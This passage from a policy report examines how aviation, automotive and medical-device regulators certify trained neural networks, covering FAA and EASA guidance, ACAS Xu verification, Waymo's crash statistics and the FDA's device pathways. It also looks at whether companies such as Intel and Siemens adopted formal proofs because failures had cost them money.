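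Even a specification that fully describes a program's answers may leave out its other effects. A sorting routine could sort a list correctly and still send a copy of it to a stranger, unless the specification or the programming language prevents it. A proof that a program returns the right answer is therefore not enough for cybersecurity.

Lahiri asks what a condition on the output would mean for a machine-learning pipeline, and Ammann had already conceded that natural language is too open for this approach. For example, a checker can confirm that a letter to a bereaved family is under 300 words and spells the name correctly, but it can't confirm that the letter is kind.

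## How aviation regulators admit and limit machine learning

Aviation already has the kind of burden-of-proof rule Russell wants. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are working out what evidence to accept when part of an aircraft's software is a trained network. They are starting with networks that stop learning before they enter service, and with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

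### Failure rates and traceability

Regulators limit how often a function may fail according to the worst outcome its failure could cause, with lower rates for worse outcomes. Nobody can test software to the strictest of these rates, because by the rule of thumb from the lift example, that would take three billion hours without a fault, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for 342 years. Regulators therefore also give each piece of software a *design assurance level*, which determines how much evidence the developer must produce about how it was built. The rates below are for airliners.

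| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous, such as death or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| None | No limit | E |

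Much of the evidence for critical software is traceability. Each line of code must serve a written requirement, and each requirement must serve a broader one, up to those for the whole aircraft. Tests must also exercise the code thoroughly, which exposes code that no requirement calls for. The FAA accepts in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that training breaks this chain, because nobody can trace a network's weights to a requirement. The coverage test also fails, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

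### What the authorities accept

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and the current one in May 2023. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes the roadmap's four levels of AI. At level 0, AI processes information without any link to a decision. At level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it takes actions under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention.

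EASA's concept papers explain what evidence applicants should provide. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers levels 1 and 2. It replaces traceability of code with what EASA calls learning assurance. The developer documents where the data came from, shows that they represent the conditions the aircraft will meet, and tests the network on separate data. The developer must also put a numerical bound on how well the network's performance carries over to new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that at first EASA will accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, which rules out learning in service, and will accept no networks at level A or B.

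EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 for comment in June 2026. It adds level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward), and symbolic AI, which includes many analyzable methods.

These papers are guidance, which EASA applies to individual projects through special conditions. On 10 November 2025, the agency also published what AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) called its first regulatory proposal on AI. The proposal adapts the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation and covers levels 1 and 2. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reported that a second proposal, to put the framework into effect, was due in 2026, but EASA's September 2026 list of recent work includes only the first.

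The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for networks that no longer change. Those regulations require equipment to do its intended job without creating an unacceptable hazard. The agency agrees on the evidence with each applicant in a document called an issue paper, and plans to write general guidance once it has seen enough projects. Its roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation, rather than grading autonomy. The FAA gives learning AI low priority because nobody can check each new version before it flies. It estimated in 2024 that the US and other authorities might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years.

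Both agencies also help write a joint industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, the first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control. It allows only offline supervised learning, and only where the safety assessment assigns level C or below.

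The committee began work in 2019 and planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed a draft in late October, with a target of 31 December. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the members have not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

The FAA also has doubts about the standard's approach, because it focuses on how developers build a network and the FAA would prefer to evaluate the finished product. It wants figures for the network's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in input. According to the roadmap, the hardest thing to show is "innocuity", meaning that whatever a system does beyond its intended function causes no unacceptable harm. Measurements of average error and a well-documented training process provide little evidence of this.

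### ACAS Xu

The best-studied neural network in aviation is a compressed version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system takes in another aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same height, and its previous advice. It then chooses one of five options: do nothing, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right.

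The designers of the original version wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move, rather than training the system on examples. They assigned a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to an unnecessary turn. A computer then worked backwards from possible collisions to find the expected penalty of each option in every situation, and stored the results in a lookup table. The FAA describes the ACAS X family, which includes this system, as a product of machine learning, but this report classes the method as analyzable because an engineer can look up any entry and see which penalties and probabilities produced it.

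The table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers. Researchers at Stanford University therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce it, one for each combination of previous advice (five options) and time interval (nine options). Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, for a total of 13,305 parameters. Together the networks have about 600,000 parameters and fit in about three megabytes.

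In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, also at Stanford, published a verifier called Reluplex and tested it on these networks. Each neuron computes max(0, *x*), so it either passes its input on or outputs zero. If we knew which neurons did which, the network would reduce to linear equations that standard software can solve, but 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids checking many of them. It starts by allowing values that violate the max(0, *x*) rule, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs keep failing.

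The researchers tested ten properties. They proved, for instance, that the network they checked always advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The check of one property ran out of time. Another property was false, because a network could change its earlier advice when it was supposed to keep that advice or report no conflict. Some proofs took more than a day of computing, and the researchers checked several properties on only one of the 45 networks. As with the image classifiers described earlier, the method was practical only because the networks were small.

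These proofs also concern one piece of advice at a time, whereas the system is meant to avoid collisions over a whole encounter. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed complete encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight, and still found encounters in which following the networks' advice led to a collision. The networks were trained on an early version of the table, but the result shows that correct proofs about individual pieces of advice do not guarantee that the system will avoid collisions.

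In December 2020, the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published the standard for ACAS Xu, which uses lookup tables. A compressed version of those tables would have trouble meeting the new joint standard, because developers normally build collision-avoidance software for airliners to level B, one level above that standard's limit.

### A simple controller in reserve

*Runtime assurance*, the two-controller design that Ammann described, is another way to use a network that nobody can verify. A monitor switches from the network to a simple certified controller before the aircraft leaves safe limits. Engineers already use versions of this design without machine learning. Since 2014, for example, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that pulls the aircraft up when its human pilot is about to hit the ground.

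Suppose a network flies an inspection drone that must stay above 50 metres. A certified limiter keeps its descent to at most 10 metres per second, and the backup controller can slow a descent by 2 metres per second every second. Stopping from full descent speed therefore takes 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres. The monitor reads the altimeter twice a second, so the drone can drop up to 5 metres between readings, and the altimeter may be wrong by up to 3 metres. If the backup takes over whenever the reading is 83 metres (50 + 25 + 5 + 3) or less, the drone will never go below 50, whichever network is flying it.

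To provide assurance, the monitor prevents the network from ever cruising at 60 metres, although level flight there would be safe. A more elaborate monitor could let the network use some of that space by taking the actual speed into account, but it would be harder to certify.

The FAA lists runtime assurance as a research topic and asks why the backup is not the main system if it can guarantee safety. The drone's backup cannot be its main system because it can stop a descent but cannot inspect anything. The FAA also asks whether the monitor's model is right and how confident anyone can be in the backup.

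The drone is an easy case because an altimeter measures the danger directly. If a network detects whether a runway is clear, the monitor needs a separate source of information about what is on the runway, and often the only candidate is another network. In a project that reported in 2020, members of the industry research group AVSI asked whether monitors of this kind could work for all machine learning. For perception, such monitors are not enough on their own.

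Placing a neural network inside a conventional system does not automatically reduce the evidence a developer must provide. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA gives no reduction merely because the network is part of a larger system, and that the FAA gave none in its first case.

### Functions approved or flown

That first case was Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level, which advises pilots on the best altitude. A compact neural network replaces a slower conventional calculation. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, since a pilot can ignore bad advice. The company described the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy its regulations. The approval covers only the method of compliance, and each product that uses the network must still show compliance by that method. In *Certifying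 the Future* (Evans, 2025), a report on an industry panel, Kyle Ford of Collins says the work with the FAA took more than a year. "It wasn't a new capability," he adds, because the aim was to test the certification process.

In Europe, several manufacturers have applied for approval of systems that use machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 summary mentions none.

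Other networks have flown only in tests:

- The Swiss company Daedalean and the FAA tested a network that guides landings from camera images. It recognised a runway that was not in its training data from almost 5 km away, according to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance*.
- Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, has demonstrated an aircraft that taxis by itself and stopped for an unexpected object without help from a pilot, as Evans reports.
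- In 2023 the US Air Force and DARPA flew trained networks in mock dogfights on the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board.

The current limits keep systems such as the landing system and the taxiing aircraft out of regular service. A network that lands an airliner without a pilot's supervision could destroy the aircraft, so it would need level A evidence, which nobody yet knows how to produce for such a network.

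### What the limits have done to adoption

The limits have slowed adoption. The joint committee has published no standard in seven years, and the first project to get through the FAA's process added no new capability. The FAA says that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to the market. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate American and European procedures could raise costs enough to keep machine learning out altogether. They work for companies that would pay those costs, but their worry is plausible for a modest function like altitude advice, which offers little benefit. Some of the delay comes from the lack of a known way to show that a network is safe, so it would have happened under any burden-of-proof rule.

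There is even stronger evidence that the limits have moved machine learning into less critical functions. Collins picked level D to make approval easier, the FAA encourages companies to do so, and the joint standard stops at level C. Both agencies intend this, because they expect experience with minor functions to help them write rules for critical ones. However, thousands of hours of good altitude advice will not by themselves justify claiming a failure rate of one in a billion.

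It is less clear whether the limits favour analyzable designs. The ACAS Xu standard kept its table, and Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby told the panel that only three functions in the company's autonomy software use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Classical methods do everything else. But he said the choice was based on performance, because learning helps most where the aircraft has to interpret what it sees. Those functions also have no good analyzable alternative. If a regulator rejects an obstacle-detection network, a human pilot will probably keep looking for obstacles.

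Aviation therefore provides a partial answer to the competitiveness objection, because regulators can hold trained networks to a demanding standard without banning them, and companies will work within it. But the FAA and EASA can do this because each network has one job, a known operating environment and fixed parameters. A chatbot has no single intended function to judge it against. Regulators applying the same rule to general-purpose AI would have no equivalent of level D altitude advice to start with, unless they first divided its uses into separate functions and assessed each one.

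## How regulators of cars and medical devices admit machine learning

Trained networks already drive taxis with no human driver and alert doctors to possible strokes on brain scans, and a mistake in either job can kill someone. The regulators who allow this ask for evidence of performance and some control over later changes, but they do not require a readable design. The evidence varies widely in strength, and for American robotaxis much of it arrived only after the cars were on the road.

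### What a carmaker has to show

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describe good practice. One of them, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a program that crashes. The carmaker lists the hazards and grades them by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent an accident. Higher grades require stricter development and testing.

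A trained network can cause an accident even when nothing has broken. For example, the camera may work perfectly while the network fails to detect a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448 covers such hazards and requires the carmaker to search for situations that a correctly working system can't handle, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, to AI. It calls for safety requirements on the network, evidence about the training data, an argument that connects the tests to the requirements, and monitoring in service.

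These documents are not laws, and the law varies by country. In Europe, an authority must approve a new type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and order a recall. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well software drives. A company that fits a driverless system to an ordinary car therefore needs no federal approval for it, although some states, including California, require permits.

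On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, use credible test methods, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it after sale, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The driverless system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules set no single numerical threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough, so two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

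The forum adopted the same rules under two older treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A vote under that agreement commits a country to consider adopting the rules into its own law, so American self-certification continues for now. The Korea Herald quotes a UN official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. WAM gave a date about a month after the vote but did not attribute it to anyone.

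### RAND's 275 million miles

Comparing the safety of a driverless car with that of a human driver takes a lot of driving, because fatal crashes are rare. In 2016, the research institute RAND calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as American drivers, who were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If the chance of a death on any one mile is *r*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Suppose a driverless fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, so that *r* is 1.09 in 100 million. Its chance of a clean run then falls to 5% when

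*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 275 million miles.

If a fleet drives this far without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This follows from the same 3/*n* rule used for the lift. RAND calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. If *m* is the number of deaths expected over a given distance at the human rate, the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 4.74. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% lower death rate would take 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like this one use a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, but the 275 million figure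 doesn't depend on that approximation.

Injuries are much easier to study. RAND's figure for human drivers was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula a fleet needs to drive about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that it is no worse. Most evidence about the safety of driverless cars therefore concerns injuries.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, uses trained networks to perceive traffic, predict what it will do and plan a path through it. The company says a separate layer of software checks each planned path. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety page.

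That is almost exactly the distance RAND's test requires, but it doesn't complete the test. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that a Waymo car was involved in a fatal crash in Dallas in August 2026. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. The formula also assumes that *r* stays the same, but Waymo's total combines miles from many versions of its software. Strictly, the count restarts at zero for any new version that might drive differently. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

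Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. The cars had significantly fewer crashes of all three kinds studied: those with any reported injury, those that set off an airbag, and those with a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% rarer, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common. Waymo's figures to June 2026 use the same methods but have not been peer-reviewed. They show about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58.

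Waymo researchers wrote that comparison, so an outside check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published one as a preprint in July 2026. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official report of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Robotaxi companies must report even contacts so slight that a human driver would just drive off, and the researchers judged that 78% of the reports across all companies were of this kind. Over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that might have gone to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The researchers acknowledge that their judgement is subjective, and the mileage still comes from Waymo because no company has to publish it.

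The two analyses agree closely on injuries overall and much less closely city by city. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo cars (company, to June 2026) | Human drivers (company) | Waymo cars (IIHS, to 2024) | Human drivers (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
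| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All areas studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Overall, Waymo's cars do 82% better than human drivers by the company's count and 81% better by the institute's. But the company's estimate of how often human drivers in San Francisco injure someone is five times the institute's. The company assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, which raises its human rate by a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from location, because the company gives more weight to crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, whereas the institute used the whole urban area. Either choice is defensible, and a regulator who wanted a numerical pass mark would have to choose one.

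Some of the advantage has little to do with driving skill. About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Both analyses leave out motorways. Even so, only a very large error in the method could explain all of an 80% reduction.

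A regulator can't approve driverless cars as a class based on Waymo's figures and has to examine each system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

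Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that hurts no one. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district counted 19 occasions in one school year when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall. The next month, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, another Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, then drove past its extended stop arms after a remote worker in Michigan gave it a wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

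A fleet can also fail all at once, since every car runs nearly the same software. Many of Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut that December, as KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports. RAND's formula treats each mile as independent of the others, so it is little help in estimating the risk of a fault that affects a thousand cars in the same hour.

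### Mobileye's provable following distance

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, has tried to prove part of driving safe. In 2017 its researchers Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua published a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The simplest rule sets the distance a car must keep from the one in front.

Assume that the car in front may brake at up to *b*₁. The car behind needs a time *t* to react, may speed up at *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b*₂ or harder. If the front car travels at *v*₁ and the rear car at *v*₂, the smallest safe distance is

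*d* = *v*₂*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₂ + *at*)² / (2*b*₂) − *v*₁² / (2*b*₁),

or zero if that comes out negative. The first two terms are how far the rear car goes before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *t* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b*₂ = 4 and *b*₁ = 8 metres per second squared. Then *d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. A car that keeps this distance, and brakes as the rule requires whenever the gap is too small, can't run into the one in front while the assumptions hold. If the front car can brake at 10 instead of 8, the safe distance rises to about 45 metres and the proof for 40 no longer applies. A larger margin covers more cases, but other drivers will pull into the gap.

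Further rules cover situations such as cutting in, right of way and blocked views. The rules act as a gatekeeper, much as runtime assurance does in aviation, so the planner can be a trained network. Mobileye's model aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, though another driver can still hit it.

All of this depends on knowing where the other vehicles are, which trained perception networks determine. If the networks fail to detect a motorcycle, the formula will classify driving into it as safe. No formula defines what a motorcycle looks like, so Mobileye uses statistics to assess perception. *Automated Driving System Safety* reports Mobileye's estimate that road testing alone would take 30 billion miles to demonstrate a 99.9% improvement on human drivers. Mobileye therefore builds two perception systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar (which measures distance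 with laser light), and tests each separately.

Suppose each system misses a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours. About 90,000 hours without a miss would demonstrate that rate for each. If the misses are independent, both systems miss in the same hour once in 900 million hours. But if just 1% of one system's misses have a cause that also makes the other miss, such as heavy spray, the joint rate is about once in 3 million hours, or 300 times worse. The saving in test miles therefore depends on the misses being independent, which is very hard to test. Mobileye's rules provide a safety guarantee for decisions, but its evidence for perception is still the same kind as Waymo's.

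### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of authorised medical devices that use AI, which had about 1,250 entries in July 2025. About three quarters are for radiology, where a network might mark a suspicious spot on a scan or move an urgent case up a doctor's queue.

More than 95% of the machine-learning medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reached the market through 510(k), which requires the maker to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. In 2018 the FDA used De Novo to authorise ContaCT, which alerts a specialist to a possible stroke. The company had compared its results on 300 stored scans with the readings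 of two neuroradiologists. Makers of later alert systems could use 510(k), with ContaCT as the device for comparison.

Few of these devices have been through a randomised trial. Lin and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices authorised up to 2023 mentioned randomised trials for only six. Nearly half of the summaries did not state a study design, so the true number may be higher. Testing whether software can spot a fracture doesn't always require a randomised trial, because stored scans with known answers are enough. But those scans can't show whether patients end up healthier, or how doctors behave once they start relying on the alerts.

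Results from stored scans may also not carry over to another hospital. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. They could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, and may have used this to predict pneumonia, which was much more common at one hospital system than at another.

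The FDA can demand better evidence. IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage in people with diabetes, was the first system it authorised to give a diagnostic result without a doctor interpreting the image. The company ran a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Under thresholds set in advance, the system had to detect more than 85% of the patients with significant damage and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87% and cleared 90%. This requirement is close to Russell's burden-of-proof rule, and the company met it with a trained network. The system missed about one in eight patients with significant damage, which regulators could accept because many people with diabetes were getting no eye examination.

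Another analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 linked 60 of 950 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls occurred within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more frequent among devices with no reported clinical validation.

### Frozen models and planned changes

Neural networks in medical devices are usually frozen after authorisation, like the AI the FAA calls "learned". A frozen network can't benefit from new data, and under the ordinary rules its maker must apply again if it retrains the network in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

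Congress created an alternative in 2022, the *predetermined change control plan*, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the maker describes which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

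For example, the maker of an eye-screening system might plan to retrain it for a second type of camera. The plan could require the maker to test the retrained system on 1,000 pictures it has never seen, and to cancel the update if detection falls below 87% on either camera. The plan would not cover using the system to look for glaucoma, because that would be a new purpose. The guidance also allows for a device that updates itself automatically, within limits the maker specifies beforehand. Car regulators have no equivalent for a fleet whose software changes every few weeks, though the new UN rules require audited processes for managing changes.

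### Generative models

Chatbots and other generative models fit this system badly. A fracture detector gives one of two answers, so a tester can count the errors. A model that writes a paragraph can be wrong in many ways and may answer differently if someone rewords the question. A manufacturer that builds on another company's model also may not control when that model changes.

The FDA has no separate approval route for generative models. In October 2023 it stated that it had authorised no device powered by a large language model, and its advisers met in November 2024 to discuss how to evaluate such devices. They met again a year later to discuss mental health, a field in which the agency had still authorised no generative device. The FDA can clear devices built on large general models if their output is narrow. In 2025 it cleared a rib fracture alert that Aidoc had built on what the company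 calls a foundation model, a large network trained for many tasks. The alert covers only one condition, so testers can count its errors as they would for earlier devices.

Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A company can therefore offer a general assistant without showing the FDA how often its medical answers are right, even though many people ask chatbots about their health.

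American law gives readable software an advantage in one case. A program that advises doctors can avoid device regulation if it lets them independently review the basis of its recommendation and doesn't analyse medical images. A points system of the kind Rudin favours would often qualify. The advantage is limited, and in January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on such software, so more programs can now avoid review. Elsewhere, the FDA and the car regulators judge what a product does and how its maker controls changes, and they don't favour analysable methods over networks.

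### What the two industries imply for assurable designs

Evidence about a trained network can satisfy a safety regulator. IDx-DR passed a test it could have failed, and Waymo's injury record is better evidence of safety than most new drivers could offer. Banning trained networks for uses like these would lead to more deaths if their replacements were analyzable methods that missed more disease or human drivers who crashed more often.

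Russell is concerned with general-purpose systems, which don't meet the conditions these methods depend on. People agree on what counts as an injury crash and know how many miles the cars have driven. Failures are frequent enough to count, and each one harms few people. A general-purpose assistant has no unit of use comparable to a mile, and nobody could estimate the rate of a catastrophe by waiting for several to happen. Even if regulators split off some uses as separate products, like Aidoc's alert, the rest would still have no test.

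A burden-of-proof rule also has to settle whether the proof must come before deployment. Waymo collected most of its miles by selling rides, which American law allowed before anyone could know the injury rate. If regulators had first required 275 million failure-free miles, even RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock would have taken until about 2028. Waymo limited the risk to the public while it gathered evidence by testing with human drivers ready to take over and then expanding city by city. A legislature adopting Russell's rule for AI would have to decide whether evidence from supervised, limited deployment counts towards the proof. If it does, trained networks can qualify wherever early mistakes are small and visible. Otherwise, developers would need the kind of evidence that Mobileye has for its following distance but still lacks for its cameras.

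## Whether buyers in regulated industries pay for assurance

Lawmakers might not have to require assurable designs if customers insisted on them. Russell made a similar argument in early 2026, calling the supposed conflict between safety and growth "a complete fallacy" (quoted in Sinha, *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*). He said there would be no air travel without safety, because people won't board an unsafe aeroplane, and that in the long run they won't use unsafe AI either.

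So far, people have used deep learning in growing numbers. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024, and it has grown since. A 2026 Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, describes the industry's growth as "phenomenal" and also covers accusations that chatbots encouraged suicides and murders.

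Air travel differs from AI because a plane crash is public and kills the customers, whereas a chatbot usually harms one person in private, or a stranger who never chose to use it. Passengers also rely on regulators to inspect aircraft. In the same interview, Russell says the most effective strategy is probably to activate public opinion, so he isn't proposing to leave safety to the market. His air travel argument works better as a reply to people who fear that safety rules would destroy the industry. For demand alone to reward assurable designs, buyers would have to know what a failure costs and expect to pay for it themselves. Some buyers and manufacturers have been in that position.

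### Intel's division fault

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. The chip looked up part of each answer in a table with missing entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) examines the circuit and identifies 16 missing entries, five of which cause errors. Intel estimated that a user would meet the fault once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated once every 24 days and stopped selling Pentium computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *30 year old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*. Intel then agreed to replace the faulty chips, at a cost of $475 million.

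After the Pentium division bug, Intel's managers told their engineers never to let it happen again, and in 1996 the company began proving properties of the Pentium's arithmetic unit. This account comes from *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019), a blog post from Cadence, which sells verification tools. For the Pentium 4, launched in 2000, Intel's engineers wrote more than 10,000 proofs, which exposed over 100 faults. The engineers believed that about 20 of these would have escaped every other check before manufacture. One was a multiplication error that random testing would trigger about once in 5 × 10²⁰ tries.

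Intel later used proofs in place of most testing for the part of the Core i7 that carries out calculations. A single instruction there can take two 80-bit numbers, which gives 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that the work took about 20 person-years, with a team about as large as a normal testing team or slightly larger. Three faults still reached the first chips, the fewest for any major part of the processor. One got through because a specification was incomplete, another because nobody had yet verified that piece of logic, and the third because the circuit correctly followed a protocol that was wrong.

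At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, those 20 person-years cost $5 million, or about 1% of the bill for the 1994 fault. The proofs would pay for themselves if they removed a 1-in-95 chance of another such bill, even before counting the tests they replaced. Intel has kept paying for such proofs. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021), by two Intel engineers, reports that this kind of verification has been standard in virtually all Core projects for two decades.

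Intel chose proofs because the failure had cost it money, though, not because chip buyers asked for them. Buyers wanted chips that divided correctly. The proofs also didn't reduce what the chips could do, whereas a company that replaces a trained network with an analyzable method may lose some of the capabilities it was selling.

### Trains, aircraft and cloud computing

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, asked for proofs. Dmitrieva (2014), in *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP*, explains that proof work on an earlier train-control system had uncovered ten unsafe bugs that testing had missed. For the driverless line 14, which opened in 1998, RATP wanted software that was safe in its first release. The supplier, now part of Siemens, used the B method, in which engineers start from a mathematical specification and turn it into a program in stages, proving at each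 stage that the more detailed version still satisfies the previous one.

The finished program had 86,000 lines of code and required 27,800 proofs. According to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a mailing-list post, software found most of them automatically. People had to guide the other 8.1%, or about 2,250, which took 7.1 person-months at roughly 15 proofs per working day. That is far less than the eleven person-years for seL4, but it covers only interactive proof time and only the properties that matter for safety.

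Siemens engineers claim in *B in Large-Scale Projects* that the method costs no more than conventional programming, and less over the whole development. Siemens later used it for New York's Canarsie line. CLEARSY, which sells the proof tool, says in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* that it would never have developed the tool without RATP. Both companies have an interest in these claims, but Siemens's continued use of the method is some evidence that it found the costs acceptable.

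Airbus has used mathematical proof to check software that regulators already required it to test heavily. According to its developers, the code analyser Astrée proved automatically in 2003 that the A340's main flight-control program, which had 132,000 lines of code, contained no run-time errors such as division by zero. Airbus engineers later tried the verified compiler CompCert on flight-control code. They normally left compiler optimisations off so they could match the machine instructions to the source code. With CompCert they could turn some optimisations on, and the worst-case running time fell by about 12%.

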